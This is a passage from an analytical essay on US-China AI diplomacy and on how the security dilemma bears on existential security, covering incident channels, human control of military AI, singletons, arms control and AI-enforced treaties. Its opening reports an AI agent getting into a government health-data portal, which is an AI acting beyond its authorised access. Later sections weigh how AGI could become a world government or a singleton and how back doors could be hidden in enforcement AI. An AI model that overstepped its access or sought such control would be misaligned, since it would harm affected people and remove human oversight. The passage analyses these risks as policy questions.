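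A developer has to notice a mistake before anyone can report it. CCTV News reports that an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health-data portal in June 2026. OpenAI discovered this only in August and told Australia on 10 September. If the agent had entered a Chinese system instead, China might have retaliated long before the explanation arrived.

An attacker could also use the channel to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident. A message saying "that was our agent, and we have stopped it" is as easy to send after a deliberate attack as after a real accident. Attaching the agent's logs would make the message more credible, but the logs might reveal how the agent works and what else it had broken into.

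*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. A Chinese commentary, 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, identified the same gaps and called for the November dialogue to settle what countries must report, how quickly, and what happens if they don't. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that by 17 November public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Kevin Rudd, the head of the Asia Society, told CCTV that he understood the channel was already running.

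Even a well-staffed channel works only if both sides answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

### Shenzhen and the missing dialogue

The United States and China planned to hold the next round of their AI dialogue in November, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), or by November, according to the White House. On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share good practice for testing advanced models before release. In September, Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

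Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but it is doubtful that the separate dialogue between officials took place. Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it on 24 November as scheduled for that month, and neither government appears to have announced a session by early December. Officials may have met quietly, or they may regard the summit as the November exchange. Either way, they have not published the rules that the incident channel lacks.

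After the summit, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". This goes further than the Lima statement, which called for human control only over the use of nuclear weapons. The military wording comes from Bessent. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), Xi said more generally that both countries should prevent AI risks and keep AI under human control.

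Keeping the promise could put a country at a disadvantage in a war where machines react faster than people, so it would be a meaningful signal if each side could see the other keeping it. But "major" has no public definition, and a human who approves every recommendation within seconds would meet the wording. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the arrangement will work.

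| Step | Would it cost an aggressor much? | Can the other side check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use, November 2024 | No | No |
| Agreement in Beijing to hold talks, May 2026 | No | Only that the talks happen |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | A little, if it has to admit failures | Partly, when it discovers an incident itself |
| Human involvement in major military action, November 2026 | Possibly, in a very fast war | No |

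American chip policy has meanwhile hurt China far more than any of these agreements has hurt either side. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent also called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He insisted that this competition would not affect the military understanding. A Chinese planner who reads both remarks has to weigh a vague promise that nobody can check against a restriction that takes effect at once.

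In the Caixin article, law professor Gilad Abiri proposes that the governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system, since incident reports help only after something has gone wrong. Common rules on testing would not limit either country's military, but each government could see whether the other's companies published their test results. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

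## Can humanity ever become secure if defence keeps creating threats?

In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord proposed a long-term plan for humanity in three stages. Humanity would first reach existential security, where the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse is low and stays low. It would then spend an extended period, which Ord calls the long reflection, deciding what kind of future it wants, before setting out to achieve that future. Safety comes first because extinction, unlike most mistakes, cannot be corrected later.

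Ord doesn't ask for zero existential risk, and thinks that trying to reach it could backfire. *What is existential security* quotes an example from his book. At a steady risk of 1 per cent a century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average, only a twentieth as long as it has already survived. But if the risk fell by a tenth every century (1 per cent, 0.9 per cent, 0.81 per cent and so on), humanity would have a 90 per cent chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe.

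The security dilemma could prevent this plan from working. If each protective step leads rivals to respond dangerously, the total risk may never fall. The first stage would then never end, so the long reflection would never begin.

### How strong would the reactions have to be?

Invented numbers can illustrate when the objection succeeds. Suppose the risk of catastrophe starts at 1 per cent a year, and each decade's new defences halve it. The risk is about 10 per cent in the first decade, 5 per cent in the second and 2.5 per cent in the third. If the halving continues forever, humanity has about an 82 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely.

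Now suppose that rivals' reactions undo 80 per cent of each reduction. The first round of defences cuts the annual risk from 1 per cent to 0.5, but the reactions push it back up to 0.9. The risk therefore falls by only a tenth each decade, and the chance of surviving indefinitely drops to 37 per cent.

| Share of each reduction that reactions restore | Annual risk after a century | Chance of surviving the century | Chance of surviving indefinitely |
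|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001% | 82% | 82% |
| 50% | 0.06% | 68% | 67% |
| 80% | 0.35% | 52% | 37% |
| 90% | 0.6% | 45% | 13% |
| 100% | 1% | 37% | Practically none |
| 120% | 2.6% | 20% | Practically none |

If r is the risk in the first decade and c is the fraction by which the risk falls each decade, the chance of surviving indefinitely is roughly e^(−r/c). Without reactions, r is 0.1 and c is 0.5, which gives e^(−0.2), or 82 per cent. Reactions that restore 80 per cent of each reduction cut c to 0.1, which lowers the chance to e^(−1), or 37 per cent. Ord's example also has a c of 0.1, but his estimate is much higher because his periods are centuries and his r is only 0.01.

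The starting risk therefore matters as much as the reactions. Ord put the total risk over the next century at one in six, or about 0.18 per cent a year if spread evenly. From there, humanity's chance of long-run survival would be 96 per cent without reactions and 83 per cent if reactions cancelled four-fifths of each reduction in risk.

As in Richardson's model of arms races, the danger fades if each reaction is weaker than the step that provoked it, but it may fade too slowly. If reactions undo 90 per cent of each reduction in risk, humanity probably doesn't survive long enough to benefit, although the risk keeps falling.

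Nobody has measured how much of a defence's benefit is cancelled by other people's reactions to it, and the share must differ greatly between defences. It is probably close to zero for cleaner indoor air and may reach 100 per cent for a missile shield. Even asteroid defence can look threatening. In 1994 Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned that a technology able to push an asteroid away from Earth could also push a harmless one towards it. If half of each decade's reduction in risk came from measures that alarmed nobody, and reactions completely cancelled the other half, humanity would still have a 67 per cent chance of long-run survival. Choosing defences that provoke little reaction could therefore improve that chance a great deal.

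The table also assumes that inventors create no new dangers. Suppose instead that every decade they add 0.05 percentage points to the annual risk, while defences still halve it and no rival reacts. The risk then settles at about 0.1 per cent a year, and catastrophe comes after 1,000 years on average. Ord hopes that humanity will eventually run out of dangerous things to invent, and that better institutions will reduce the risk in many centuries at once. Deudney (2024), in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, is less hopeful. He describes rivals unable to stop developing new weapons, with every arms control agreement facing "chronic, almost planned, obsolescence".

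### One authority over everyone

States would have no rivals to frighten if a single authority stood above them all. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a world order a singleton. It has one decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that enforced a few rules and otherwise left people alone. It could even be a moral code that nearly everyone followed and helped to enforce. Any of these could end arms races, and Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that one will eventually form.

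His main worry is that a singleton might turn out badly. When a single state fails, other states may overtake it, take in its emigrants or give its people a better example. A failing singleton would have no other states to do this, and with good enough surveillance it might last forever. Ord counts an inescapable dystopia as an existential catastrophe, so a permanent world tyranny would defeat his plan even if it prevented every war.

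Trying to create a singleton could also start the war it was meant to prevent, because rivals fear domination more than almost anything else. Suppose a bid for world power has a 30 per cent chance of causing a catastrophic war and, if it succeeds, a 20 per cent chance of becoming a lasting tyranny. It then turns out well 56 per cent of the time, compared with the table's 82 per cent for a world without reactions and 37 per cent for a world in which reactions restore most of the danger. A singleton therefore looks most attractive in the second world, but trying to create one is probably also most dangerous there. Rivals who react that strongly to ordinary defences would probably fight harder against a bid to rule them. If that raises the chance of war to 60 per cent, the bid turns out well only 32 per cent of the time.

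Campbell Craig of Cardiff University accepts the need for a world state, but not one led by a single country. In *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, he argues that only a state with a monopoly on war-making weapons could reliably end the danger of nuclear war. His main historical example is the Baruch Plan, which the United States put to the United Nations in June 1946. The plan would have placed atomic energy under international control, but the United States would have handed over nothing until a full inspection system was working. Under the plan, no country could have vetoed Security Council action against a violator.

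Stalin expected Americans to run the inspections and supply the troops, and Craig thinks he was right. American leaders were no more trusting. They had just learned of Soviet atomic spying, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought that even a 99 per cent guarantee against cheating would not be enough. At the time, only the United States had the bomb, and it had very few. Craig wants the great powers to compromise because they all face extinction, but they did not compromise during the Cold War, when they had the same reason to.

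AI might produce a singleton without any treaty. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note by the philosopher William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, considers what would happen if the first project to build AGI quickly built superintelligence too. The project might then become a de facto world government. Countries outside the project could anticipate this and steal its models, cut corners on safety to catch up, or attack it.

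MacAskill and Hadshar tentatively suggest that a coalition of democracies should run the project under a temporary agreement, which the members would renegotiate after some years. Countries outside the coalition would receive large benefits and credible assurances that it would respect their sovereignty. Early benefits could reassure them, but the assurances about sovereignty are harder to believe, because the coalition would have to keep them even after becoming strong enough to break them. China would presumably be outside the coalition, and might see the offer much as Stalin saw the Baruch Plan.

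### Restraint without a world state

Daniel Deudney, an American political scientist, thinks people need protection from an all-powerful government as well as from war between states. He proposes a union in which neither the members nor any central body would have nuclear weapons ready to use. Members would declare and shrink their stocks of bomb-usable uranium and plutonium, which he says would all fit in a school gymnasium. They would keep the means to rebuild weapons at isolated, heavily defended sites that other members could monitor. Members could also leave the union.

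Deudney wants to "lengthen the fuse", so that a long time passes between deciding to use nuclear weapons and being able to use them. Suppose it takes 60 days to rebuild a weapon, and the other members notice within 10 days that one of them has started. If they start rebuilding at once, the cheating member has a monopoly for at most 10 days, and must use it against sites built to withstand attack.

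Craig replies that missiles are easy to hide, and that a government with a few finished ones wouldn't need to rebuild anything. A union would need many of the powers of a world state to find them all. He also expects the United States to dominate any liberal union, and Russia and China to stay out as a result.

Craig is right that no inspection can give complete certainty, but governments may not need it. In the original stag hunt, where mutual restraint is worth 4, a government needs 99 per cent confidence only if being caught disarmed is as bad as −97. If the ability to rebuild improves that outcome to −7, it needs only 90 per cent, though even that would be hard for Washington and Beijing to reach.

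The union would also have to last. Deudney credits ideas like his with helping Reagan and Gorbachev to end the Cold War, but he admits that their achievements have been unravelling since about 2000. He blames governments for not persisting, which may be fair, but existential security would require them to persist for centuries, under leaders who had no part in the original bargain.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), would delay the danger from AI, but its limits on computing power would become obsolete, as Deudney fears will happen to arms control in general. His remedy is to restrain weapons earlier, at the research stage, by opening laboratories to foreign scientists, as the physicist Niels Bohr proposed in 1950. Opening AI laboratories would reassure rivals about the research being done there, but it would also teach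 those rivals how to do the same research.

### A dilemma that nobody ends

Craig writes that after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the superpowers settled for managing their rivalry. They kept enough weapons to deter each other and agreed on some limits, so they did not have to choose between a world state and a war of conquest. The same approach to AI would mean crisis communication channels, partial agreements and constant watchfulness, with no expectation that the rivalry would end.

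The absence of nuclear war so far is weaker evidence for lasting security than it looks. The world has had at least two nuclear powers for 77 years, since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1 per cent in each of those years, the chance of avoiding one throughout would still have been 46 per cent. Even at 3 per cent a year, it would have been about 10 per cent. The record makes very high estimates of the risk hard to believe, but we cannot use it to tell whether the risk is 1 per cent a year or a tenth of that.

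In *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, Lewis-Jones (2025) argues that managed deterrence is a gamble and can never provide existential security. He thinks leaders are too confident that they can control a nuclear crisis, and cites research that attributes much of their past success to luck. He also describes 15 war games about Taiwan, three of which ended in a strategic nuclear exchange. His alternative is "common security", in which states seek safety with their adversaries instead of against them. This describes the end of the dilemma well, but frightened governments still have to find a way to reach it.

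Lewis-Jones's objection depends on how low the risk can go. Most nuclear wars would probably leave survivors who could rebuild, so the risk of permanent ruin is lower than the risk of war. *What is existential security* also points out that risk need not keep falling if it reaches a very low level. At one in 100,000 a year, humanity would have a 90 per cent chance of surviving the next 10,000 years, even if governments still distrusted each other. At one in 1,000 a year, the same 90 per cent chance would cover only about a century. Managing the risk as governments did in the Cold War may therefore give humanity a few generations, which is valuable if people use that time to find a better arrangement.

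### Reflecting before the danger has passed

MacAskill, who once promoted the long reflection with Ord, now treats it as one version of a broader aim he calls viatopia. In Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, he defines this as a society on track for a future close to the best possible, even if nobody yet knows what that future is. He still lists very low catastrophic risk among the things such a society would probably need. But he adds that the reflection might not take many years, because superintelligence could do so much thinking so quickly.

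MacAskill's recent work also gives reasons not to postpone all reflection until humanity is safe. *Preparing for the intelligence explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. People would then face many hard-to-reverse decisions, which they could not always leave to later AI systems. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, argues that values, institutions and shares of resources could become fixed indefinitely this century. If so, a government that won a race for security might settle the main questions before the long reflection began.

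Fin Moorhouse adds in Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) that some useful bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will come out ahead. For example, suppose that two countries each have an even chance of controlling all the wealth that superintelligence creates. Each values the whole at 100 and half of it at 80, because the first half matters more to it than the second. An even split is worth 80 to each country, while the gamble is worth only 50 on average, so both would agree to split. Once one country knows it will win, it would lose 20 by splitting, so it would no longer agree.

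A bargain like this would also give countries less reason to race. In RAND's model, they are tempted to go fast because winning is worth more than losing, and an even split would remove that difference.

Early bargains can also be badly mistaken. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a summary of Moorhouse's paper, suggests capping the share of future resources that anyone can stake, requiring proof that the parties understand the deal, and letting them cancel deals that were clearly misconceived from the start. These precautions are sensible, but officials who fear an imminent attack are unlikely to think well about the distant future.

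It is also unclear who would do the reflecting. One reader of MacAskill's essay objected that "we" cannot agree on anything important, so a useful consensus is a utopian idea. The objection applies equally to Ord's version, because people who had reached safety would still disagree. Reflecting early at least threatens nobody, unless a country concludes that it must impose its own answer on everyone else.

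### Could AI make promises between states binding?

Most of these answers require promises that governments will later be tempted to break. Bostrom mentions reliable lie detection as a technology that might help a singleton form. It could show that a president meant a promise when she made it, but not whether the next president would keep it.

A machine that enforced the promise might work better. For example, two countries could jointly build an AI system to control their largest data centres and block any training run that their treaty prohibited. Each country would then rely on equipment it had helped design instead of on the other's goodwill.

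Such a machine could help even if it were far from perfect. In the original stag hunt, a government should arm if it thinks its rival is only 40 per cent likely to hold back. But if the machine would stop 45 per cent of attempts to cheat, the chance that the rival ends up unarmed rises to 67 per cent, which is just enough for the government to hold back too.

But both governments would have to believe that the machine would do what the treaty required, and developers cannot yet guarantee this for any advanced system. Each would also worry that the other had hidden a back door in it. The treaty would still need inspections, because the machine could not control a secret data centre that a government had never connected to it.

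If the machine were powerful enough to search for secret data centres and shut them down, both governments would find it hard to cheat, but also hard to resist the machine. It would then be close to the superintelligent singleton that Bostrom describes, and an error in its goals could be permanent. MacAskill and Hadshar note that the governing board of an AGI project would by default have the final say over any constitution its AI followed. Similarly, whoever could rewrite the machine's instructions would have the power that the treaty was meant to deny everyone.

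The two governments could each hold a key, with both keys needed to change the instructions. They could then correct a mistake that hurt them both, but a government that gained from a mistake could refuse to turn its key.
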